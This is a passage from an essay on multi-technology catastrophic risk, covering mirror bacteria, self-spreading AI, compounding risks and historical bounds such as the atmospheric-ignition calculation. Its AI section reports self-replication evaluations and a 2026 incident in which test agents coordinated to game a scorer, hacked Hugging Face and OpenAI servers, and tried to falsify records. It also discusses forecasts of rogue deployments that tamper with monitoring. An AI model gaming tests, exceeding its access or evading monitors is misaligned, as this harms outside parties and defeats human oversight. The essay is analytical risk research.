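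The warning rests on how much of biology depends on the shape of molecules. An immune system recognises a microbe when the microbe's molecules fit its receptors, and a mirror molecule fits them badly, like a left hand in a right-hand glove. Vertebrate immune systems also cut a microbe's proteins into pieces and display them in order to make antibodies. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and often fail to trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues think that plants and invertebrates have similar weaknesses, although scientists know less about them.

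Most bacteria that cause disease have specialised mechanisms for getting past their host's defences, which limits the species they can infect. Mirror bacteria might not need such mechanisms. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small wounds and leaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them away. If it failed to detect mirror bacteria, they might keep multiplying. They would then be able to infect an unusually broad range of species, perhaps including people, livestock and crops.

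Outside the body, other organisms normally limit bacterial populations. Viruses called phages infect bacteria, larger microbes eat them, and rivals poison them with antibiotics. Phages could not infect a mirror bacterium, because they depend on the machinery of an ordinary cell. Adamala and colleagues expect that many predators and antibiotics would fail as well. They compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural enemies, and say the bacteria would evolve and diversify as they spread.

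Their central claim is that they "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium that causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They do not put a probability on it. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse summarise the 300-page technical report that accompanied the article. They also describe the risks as uncertain, but think it best not to find out.

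Adamala and colleagues do not think the safeguards of Asilomar are enough for mirror bacteria. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, much as earlier researchers weakened *E. coli*. But bacteria can evolve to lose such a dependence, laboratories have accidents, and anyone who had the weakened organism could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem.

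### Reasons for doubt

The most obvious weakness of a mirror bacterium is that it could not digest much of the food that ordinary life produces, because the molecules in that food have the wrong handedness. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that such a bacterium would start at a metabolic disadvantage. Adamala and colleagues agree, but point out that some nutrients have no handedness and that several common bacteria can live on these alone. They believe that natural environments and the bodies of possible hosts contain enough of these nutrients for a mirror bacterium.

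*Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), a Russian-language article from kz24.news, reports a different doubt raised by British government advisers. The mirrored structure that hides a bacterium from the immune system might also stop it from infecting a host in some of the usual ways, which depend on fitting the molecules of the host's cells. This is a reason to doubt the threat from a mirror version of a specialised germ, but it seems less relevant to the scenario that worries Adamala and colleagues, in which the bacterium needs no such mechanism and grows where nothing removes it.

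The disagreement is about two unknown rates, how often mirror bacteria would divide and how often they would die. Suppose that births balance deaths in an ordinary soil bacterium, so its reproduction number is 1. A mirror version finds less food and divides only 40% as often. If it also dies only 30% as often, because most of its natural enemies cannot harm it, its reproduction number is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3, and it spreads. If it dies 50% as often, the number is 0.8 and it dies out. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium, and both would presumably be different in a pond, a wheat field and a human lung. To show that mirror bacteria are safe, someone would have to show that the number is below 1 in all of these places and will stay below 1 as the bacteria evolve.

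The date is also uncertain. Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it could come within 10 to 30 years. Adamala told Scientific American that she could list everything that still needs to happen and none of it depends on breakthroughs that might never come.

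By October 2026 the warning had reached governments but had not produced much policy. In July, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had not yet set out how they would respond. RAND, the American research organisation that published the paper, has also proposed a strategy to prevent the creation of mirror organisms. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises its main points, including that there are few reliable early warning signs and that the United States should work with China. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board also gave a warning in 2026, as kz24.news reports, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the subject. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* ("Mirror life") reports that US government documents on dangerous biological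 research now mention mirror organisms, and that the White House may be preparing restrictions. Hardly anyone in this discussion wants to stop work on single mirror molecules, which cannot copy themselves and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

### Physics and ecology

Freitas could calculate a limit for grey goo because he assumed the worst about its biology, that the machines eat everything and have no predators. That leaves only physical limits to slow them down. The amount of sunlight and the mass of living things are known, and the machines' heat must escape through the same atmosphere wherever they are. The calculation has one very uncertain input, the energy needed per kilogram, but anyone who disagrees with Freitas's figure can substitute another, as Finney did.

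The same method works for bacteria, but the bound it gives is too loose to be useful. A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. If it kept doubling every 20 minutes, its descendants would weigh as much as all life on Earth after 102 doublings, or 34 hours. Bacteria have never done this in billions of years, because they run out of food and other organisms kill them long before physical limits would stop them. A useful bound on an engineered bacterium therefore has to come from ecology. Ecology provided a reasonable bound for the bacteria discussed at Asilomar, because they were weakened relatives of a well-understood microbe and the organisms that kill them were still present.

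Mirror bacteria would escape an unknown number of those enemies. Ecologists cannot calculate what would follow, and invasive species have often surprised them, even familiar plants and animals from other continents. Adamala and colleagues suggest reducing this uncertainty by studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, which does not require a living mirror cell. If some common immune defence turned out to work against mirror bacteria, the danger to people and animals would look much smaller.

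Experiments of that kind cannot show how a whole organism would fare in soil or seawater. At Asilomar, researchers could begin with weak strains, feed them to mice and relax the rules as results came in. The RAND strategy assumes that mirror life cannot be tested in such steps, because the first successful experiment might already make containment impossible. A dry replicator might be easier to test in stages, since engineers could try out its arms and conveyors separately, in a machine that cannot feed itself.

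## AI that spreads through networks

Computer programs have copied themselves across networks for decades, so people can study real outbreaks, which they cannot do with mirror bacteria. But "self-assembling AI", a loose term for AI that spreads or organises itself without human help, can mean three different things.

AI that spreads through networks can mean a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A worm is small, runs on ordinary machines and needs only a security weakness that many of them share. People stop it by repairing the weakness, disconnecting machines and deleting copies.

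AI that spreads through networks can also mean a model that copies itself and keeps itself running. Such a model has to copy its weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training. A fairly small model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes 72 minutes. Compressing each weight to half a byte would cut that to 18 minutes. The copy then needs a powerful graphics processor to run at a useful speed. The model must either pay to rent one or use one without its owner noticing. A shortage of processors, an unpaid bill or an alert owner could stop it.

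Spreading through networks can also mean that many separate AI agents start to act together. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, over many steps. Agents can cooperate without copying anything if they can exchange messages, and they can keep using the computers of whoever launched them. Switching off those computers would stop them, but somebody would first have to notice that they were cooperating.

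### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell University graduate student, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He apparently wanted to show how poor network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, and it did not destroy files.

The American appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 explained what went wrong. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris realised that programmers could protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway in one out of every seven such cases. He expected the extra copies to do little harm because shutting down a computer stopped the worm, and people typically shut their computers down every week or two.

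Morris had badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would try to infect the same machine. An infected computer that was tried seven times between restarts collected one extra copy on average, so one that was tried 700 times collected a hundred. Many machines slowed to a crawl or crashed within hours. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late.

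Accounts of the worm usually say that it infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the Internet. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later wrote that he was there when people came up with this figure. Someone guessed that the Internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10% of them.

Morris knew every line of his program, but how fast it multiplied also depended on the network, which he understood less well. An engineer who tries to work out the limits of a program's spread from its design alone could easily make the same mistake, unless the design rules out copying, as that of Drexler's desktop factory does.

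Someone could have worked out a limit on the worm's spread beforehand, because it ran on only two kinds of computer. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a future virus that might avoid this limit by using "narrow" AI, which is very good at a few tasks but has no general intelligence. It might adapt itself to many kinds of hardware and write convincing emails to trick people into installing it. They think it could cause a global catastrophe if it infected enough machines, or a few very powerful ones such as the systems that control nuclear weapons. The danger would grow as people connected more robots and other machines that can injure someone.

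### Tests of self-copying

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models have the abilities needed to copy themselves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto a new computer and keeping it running there. In some tasks, the model has to rent computers from a cloud provider or pass a financial service's identity checks.

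AISI tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. But AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence, undetected. The models were also better at obtaining computing power and money than at the later steps of moving to a new computer and staying there.

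An average score can therefore make self-copying look easier than it is. A model that succeeds at the four steps 90%, 80%, 50% and 30% of the time averages over 60%, but if the steps are independent, it completes the whole sequence only about 11% of the time.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the later steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In their experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, an agent had to break into a vulnerable computer on a network and start a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights are public, copied itself in 33% of attempts and needed only one data-centre graphics processor. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 6–19% of attempts.

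Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models' weights private, so Air and colleagues had those models copy Qwen's weights instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released about nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, up from zero for GPT-5. A successful copy could then attack another computer and make more copies.

These results measure success against computers known to be vulnerable, which is only one factor in the reproduction number. If each attempt succeeds a third of the time, a copy that can try four such computers before someone removes it will produce 1.3 new copies on average, and the model will spread. But if only one computer in a thousand is both vulnerable and powerful enough, a copy would have to try about 3,000 computers to replace itself. To set a bound on the spread, someone would need to know how many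 suitable computers exist and how quickly their owners would find an intruder. Both numbers change as people repair software and buy new processors.

The experiments also do not show whether a model would try to copy itself without being prompted. AISI had found no evidence of models doing this when it published its report.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company without relying on self-copying. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

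OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because nobody could break into the software in the required way. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents left a request for help on an internal service that the agents shared, and others found it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

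At first the agents mostly asked each other for help. Later they mainly shared ideas, tools and information about how to cheat on the test. Some agents coordinated the work of others, and one sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the group useful information.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had obtained their answers.

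On 10 July, an agent posted login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed on the Internet. The next day, agents ran their first commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access to several groups of servers. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 servers, seen some private data and downloaded four private collections of code.

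The attack faded early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers do not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced three days later that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was.

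Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It stopped the tests and, by 23 July, had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

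OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions stolen credentials, private data and control of servers, but no copying of a model's weights. The agents installed small remote-control programs that carried out commands on Hugging Face's servers, while the models themselves apparently stayed on OpenAI's computers. The incident is therefore evidence about agents acting together, but little evidence about whether a model could survive on its own.

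The figures are approximate. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their data also left out a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes.

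### What people had and had not foreseen

OpenAI had foreseen that an agent might try to reach the Internet without permission, and had built the test environment partly to prevent this. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. But OpenAI had not prepared for cooperation among hundreds of agents with different tasks. The impossible tasks seem to have contributed greatly to this cooperation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

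In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong about the attack before she joined the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were trying to steal the answers. She was wrong about their number and their aim, and she had not expected so many messages, the help they gave one another or their attempts to falsify records of their own actions. Cotra studies AI risk professionally and already knew that an attack had taken place, so her mistakes are good evidence for the premise that catastrophes may start by routes that nobody has fully listed, although this attack was far from a catastrophe.

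Turchin and Denkenberger made one of the more thorough attempts to list the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and found several dozen scenarios. They sort these by how powerful the AI is, from narrow AI to systems that control the world, and by whose actions cause the harm. The cause might be a programmer's error, a terrorist, a company that takes risks for profit, an AI with the wrong goals, or the interaction of many agents.

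Their examples of interaction between many agents include mass unemployment, an economy that no longer needs people and a cold war between two AIs. None of these is much like agents from one company working together to cheat on a test. But they set out to cover only disasters that would end civilisation or kill everyone. They also say that their list probably omits some of the most serious risks, and that they left out some scenarios to avoid giving terrorists ideas.

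They argue that the number of scenarios suggests there are more to come, but a complete list could also be long. Repeated events that do not fit the list would be better evidence that it is incomplete, and one event is too few to show how often that will happen.

Although OpenAI had not foreseen this kind of attack, it had seen parts of it before July. In May, during training, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and agents later used similar notes to help one another reach the Internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, but decided they did not need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, other staff rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the board. Agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

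OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. More than six weeks passed between the first unauthorised Internet access on 26 May and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have used that time to learn what the agents were doing, so the surprise was due much more to ignorance than to chance.

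### What kept the harm small

The number of agents was limited because they all ran on OpenAI's computers. Many joined the message board just after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell when their runs ended. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part, so there were few left to recruit.

This ceiling would have been easy to calculate in advance, but it limited only the number of attackers. One agent found the credentials and shared them with all the others, so a group a tenth of the size might have done almost as much damage. As with Maxwell's spark, the damage also depended on the surroundings, in this case what strangers had left exposed on the Internet, and nobody could have learned that by inspecting OpenAI's test environment.

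The harm was also limited because the agents were seeking information about a scorer, and disrupting Hugging Face's service would not have helped them get it. They did propose a change to the company's private source code, but it never reached the software in use. If it had, the harm might have spread to other companies that rely on Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part, including one that reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left the board. These refusals did not protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents continued.

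OpenAI tested afterwards whether its usual safeguards would have helped. It had switched some of them off to measure what the models could do. It found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. It also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when so many agents are running. If it had applied equally to all 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and they could still have shared whatever one of them found.

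Stopping the agents did not remove what they had learned. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. In effect, the ability to break in had spread from one model to another, although neither had copied itself. Counting only copies of a model would miss this kind of spread, and cleaning up after it requires finding the files as well as shutting down the agents.

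Cotra expects some of the limits that held in July to weaken soon. She wrote in August 2026 that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting "rogue deployment", in which agents run inside an AI company without its knowledge. She thinks they could then bring newer models into the group, interfere with the systems that monitor them and perhaps take control of the company. She estimated that the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

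There is no agreed scale for measuring that distance, so it is hard to know what "halfway" means. One reader of her essay doubted that agents would have the means to take over within six months, whether through advanced nanotechnology or a robot coup. But her six-month forecast covers only the hidden deployment, and events could prove it wrong by the end of February 2027. Such agents would not need money or stolen processors, because the company would unknowingly be paying for their computers. The company could still switch those computers off, but it might not know which ones they were if the agents had tampered with its monitoring.

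## Catastrophes from several technologies at once

People usually study grey goo, mirror bacteria and runaway AI separately, but if the polycatastrophic claim is right, dangers like these will exist at the same time. Global Challenges' *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) found surprisingly little research on how global risks affect one another. The risks could be independent, or one cause could raise several together, as when a war leads governments to neglect safety in every kind of laboratory. One catastrophe could also trigger another, for example if an AI that had escaped human control designed a virus.

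### Ten small risks

Suppose ten technologies each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independently of one another. The chance of a year without any catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, so the combined risk is about 1% a year. Over a century, the combined risk is about 63%, compared with about 9.5% for one technology alone.

Adding the risks for all ten technologies and all hundred years gives 100%. This means an average of one catastrophe per century, not that one is certain to happen in every century. Some centuries would have two or three, and about 37% would have none.

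Now suppose the risks share a cause. A major war breaks out in one year out of a hundred and raises each technology's risk to 5% for that year. Each technology's average risk stays at 0.1% if its risk in a peaceful year is about 0.05%. In the most extreme case, the ten catastrophes always happen together or not at all.

| How the ten risks are related | At least one catastrophe in a century | Two or more in the same year, at least once in a century |
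|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 0.4% |
| War raises all of them | 60% | 8% |
| Always together | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Every row averages one catastrophe per century. Correlation concentrates the catastrophes in fewer years, so more centuries have none, but the years that do have catastrophes have more of them on average.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each catastrophe does. If any one of them would kill everybody, only the chance of at least one matters, so correlation reduces the danger. If civilisation could recover from one catastrophe but not from two in the same year, the shared cause makes the danger nearly 19 times greater, although no technology has become riskier on average.

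One catastrophe triggering another has a similar effect. Suppose two technologies each carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a year, and a catastrophe from the first sets off one from the second one time in five. The chance of at least one catastrophe stays at about 0.2%, but the chance of both rises from one in a million to about one in 5,000.

The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is at most the sum of the individual risks, however they are related. If each of the ten risks is at most 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 1%. But each figure has to include the chance that another catastrophe triggers this one. For example, an estimate of the risk of an engineered virus based on laboratory accident records leaves out viruses designed by an escaped AI.

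### Risks that are not on the list

The sum also leaves out dangers that nobody has listed, and lists of dangers have been growing. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) dates the first plausible idea of a technological catastrophe to the start of the nuclear age and counts about ten main types of existential risk by 2018. That is roughly one new type every seven or eight years. At the same rate, a list made today would need about three more entries by 2050. The estimate is crude, partly because some additions may be old dangers that people had overlooked.

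Global Challenges lists "unknown consequences" as one of its twelve risks. Its examples include a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, computer games so addictive that large numbers of people die rather than stop playing, and experiments that make animals as intelligent as humans. Many of today's risks would have sounded ridiculous to people in the past, as these may now. Each seems very unlikely, but together they might make up a significant share of the total risk.

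Experts usually give such risks tiny probabilities. Global Challenges argues that most of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts' picture of the world is wrong. For example, an expert may calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. If one in a thousand such calculations is wrong, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure.

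Listing unknown consequences reminds people not to treat the risk as zero, but does not provide an estimate of it. Some risks that people can name also lack estimates. Global Challenges found none for a collapse of the global economic and political system, another of its twelve risks.

Global Challenges mentions a way to estimate the total risk without listing each danger. Astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations in the galaxy, perhaps because civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they can spread. The more likely this explanation is, the more danger humanity is in from all causes, including those nobody has thought of. The report calls such methods very speculative, and there are many other explanations for the lack of signs.

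### Black balls and grey balls

A single technology not listed here might be enough to destroy civilisation. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others various shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than good policy, and points out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

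Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling some of them why, which would have spread the secret further. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries, so sooner or later somebody would have used the method on a city.

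Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

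If the urn contains black balls, more active fields of research mean drawing one sooner. If one invention in a thousand were black, the chance of having drawn one would reach 50% after about 700 inventions, and ten fields would produce that many ten times as fast as one. Nobody knows the real proportion, which could be zero. The analogy slightly understates human choice, because researchers can partly foresee what their work will produce and choose not to pursue it, as when biologists decide not to make mirror bacteria.

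David Manheim, another researcher on catastrophic risk, has suggested that an accumulation of grey balls could lead to an existential catastrophe without any black ball. He argues that societies become fragile as they come to depend on complicated systems, because they lose the simpler equipment and skills that those systems replaced and may be unable to go back if the systems fail.

Small losses of this kind add up. If ten new technologies each reduce the size of the largest shock that society can absorb by 7%, together they cut it roughly in half. Shocks too large to absorb then become about twice as frequent, assuming that shocks twice as large are half as common. A regulator who examined the technologies one at a time might reasonably approve all ten, since each brings benefits and does little harm by itself.

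### When more people can cause a catastrophe

In Shovelain and Turchin's model, the risk grows because technology becomes cheaper and more people can use it. If n groups each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

With 100 groups and a p of one in 100,000, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after about 3,000 years. But if falling prices make the number of groups, n, increase exponentially, the chance grows much faster. In one illustration, meant to show n doubling every two years, the chance rises from about 1.5% to 99% in ten years. Shovelain and Turchin call such a period a "dangerous decade" and think it could start as early as the 2020s.

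Their paper is an unfinished draft, and the illustration contains two mistakes. The number of groups actually doubles about every 1.4 years, and the formula treats all the groups that exist at the end as active from the beginning. Without these mistakes, the same rise takes a little over eight doublings, or about 16 years, which is still very short compared with 3,000 years.

The value of p is a guess, but making it ten times smaller delays the rise in the curve by only about five years. The result depends much more on the assumption that p never falls. If better safeguards halved p every two years, they would exactly offset the doubling of n, and the risk would stay at 0.1% a year. In another version of the model, the technology also becomes more dangerous, and catastrophe goes from unlikely to almost certain within one doubling. The inputs for that version are also illustrative rather than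 measured.

Shovelain and Turchin think a smaller catastrophe might stop technological progress before larger ones become possible. Global risk would then be self-limiting, though the harm would still be terrible. This limit could fail if the number of dangerous groups grew too quickly, because many smaller catastrophes might then happen together. Turchin and two colleagues had earlier described a "multipandemic", in which many people release viruses at about the same time, though no single virus could cause a global catastrophe. If ten viruses each killed 5% of the population, independently of one another, they would together kill about 40%.

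### How one crisis leads to another

Polycrisis researchers study how harm passes between systems such as health, food, energy and finance. They distinguish slow stresses, which weaken a system over years, from sudden triggers, which push it into crisis. In the financial crisis of 2008, for example, the stresses included a growing trade in opaque financial products based on overvalued houses, and the trigger was the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers.

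Two systems may share a stress or a trigger, or a crisis in one may worsen the stresses in another or trigger a crisis there. The effects can also feed back into the first system. For example, climate change disrupts the habitats of wild animals and brings them into contact with people, which makes a new virus more likely to jump to humans. The resulting pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and the failure of health care makes the pandemic worse. Governments spend heavily to support their economies, which can trigger inflation, as it did after Covid-19. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then caused further crises in energy and food.

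Researchers who study larger catastrophes similarly distinguish a hazard, such as a virus or an asteroid, from the vulnerability of the society it hits. They call it amplification when the society's reactions and connections multiply the damage. In March 2021 one container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. A nuclear war could cool the climate enough to cause mass starvation in countries that no bomb had hit. An upper limit on a hazard's direct damage is therefore not an upper limit on its total consequences.

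Some researchers think the world is becoming more vulnerable to the largest shocks because it is more closely connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology that no single person understands. Connections help with small shocks, since a country with a bad harvest can buy food from abroad. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare adding connections to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do.

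The columnist Andreas Kluth argued that the concept of a "polycrisis" is unnecessary because crises have always overlapped. The political scientist Daniel Drezner criticised the arguments behind it as neo-Malthusian, meaning that they exaggerate the effects of population growth and scarce resources. Supporters of the concept say Drezner misrepresents them, but they agree that the word adds little if it refers to any crises that happen at the same time. They want to reserve it for crises that affect one another, so that researchers can test which links are real. They also accept that there were polycrises before, such as in the 1970s, but argue that the world is far more connected now.

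That seems a fair reply, but so far it is mainly a plan for research. Supporters admit that they do not yet know exactly how today's crises are connected. They have also concentrated on climate change and written much less about AI, engineered organisms or nuclear weapons. Their work provides terms for describing a polycatastrophe, but little evidence about how likely one is.

### Putting numbers on the links

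To turn a diagram of linked crises into a quantitative model, analysts have to estimate a probability for each starting event and each link, which is difficult. With those probabilities, a computer can fairly easily simulate thousands of possible histories and count how many end in catastrophe.

Small errors in estimating how many other crises each crisis triggers can greatly change the predicted total. If each crisis triggers 0.7 others on average, the formula for self-copying things gives a total of about three crises, but at 0.9 it gives ten. These totals are too high when few systems are left to fail, but they show why a cascade model needs better data than people usually have.

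The World Economic Forum has published maps of connected global risks since 2007, based on surveys of leaders and experts in the business community. The lines between risks show which ones the respondents expect to occur together, not which ones cause others. Scientists who assessed the same risks generally thought them more likely and more harmful. Even the figures for single risks vary in quality. According to Global Challenges, they range from rigorous calculations for asteroids, based on plenty of good data, to "guesstimates" by interested experts for AI.

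Models built on such inputs can still help people compare assumptions. If doubling the strength of one link hardly changes the result while doubling another makes it ten times worse, researchers know which to study first. But the total probability of catastrophe these models produce is not a useful bound, because nobody has justified the inputs.

### When one technology protects against another

Links between technologies can also reduce the danger. According to Global Challenges, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, the engineering of new organisms, could help produce vaccines against pandemics, and a safe AI could help with every kind of risk. Bostrom says that a period of vulnerability can end when people develop an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage. He thinks this may be impossible for some technologies, perhaps including nuclear weapons.

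AI could greatly reduce the total risk. Suppose it is one of the ten technologies that each carry a risk of 0.1% a year, and it halves the risk from each of the other nine. The total would then fall from about 0.9% a year without AI to about 0.55% with it, made up of 0.45% from the others and 0.1% from AI itself. On these assumptions, developing AI makes the world safer as long as its own risk is below 0.45% a year.

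But AI might also make the other technologies more dangerous. Global Challenges warns that AI could allow tiny machines and weapons to plan for themselves, removing one of their main weaknesses, and that nanotechnology could give a hostile AI more tools for gaining power. It also argues that nanotechnology and synthetic biology are similar enough for a dangerous method to pass from one to the other, but different enough that a defence against one may not work against the other.

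Protection also has to arrive in time, which was Finney's main worry about Freitas's defences against grey goo. If a new technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a perfect defence comes five years later, there is about a 23% chance that a catastrophe happens before the defence arrives.

Some protective measures create new dangers. People could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would offset the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying for long enough, the planet would warm very quickly while the survivors were still dealing with the first disaster.

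## How limits have been set before the event

A model of linked catastrophes needs a justified probability for each starting event, and for most new technologies nobody has one. But scientists have set limits on a few possible catastrophes in advance, using physical calculations, natural events that resemble the planned one, humanity's long record of survival, or expert forecasts.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

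In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned his colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from that fusion might then spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the bomb, discussed this with the physicist Arthur Compton. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men decided they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, the laboratory's head of theory, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. But when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

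Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. Fusion can spread only if it heats a new region of air faster than that region loses energy. Hot electrons cause most of the loss by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is so transparent to them. They did not know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so for their worst case they assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. Even then, they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, writing that the losses "always overcompensate the gains" in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

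They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It shrank as the air got hotter, and was only about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. However, to give the reaction a chance, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. This would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms.

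Konopinski and his colleagues were less confident at the end of their report. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that they noted a "distant probability" that the fire could spread in some more complicated way, and called for more work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. The experiments came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. For security reasons, the young scientists who used it were not told why anyone wanted the data. Wiescher and Langanke report that nuclei fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. By then the United States was developing bombs up to a thousand times as powerful as the first.

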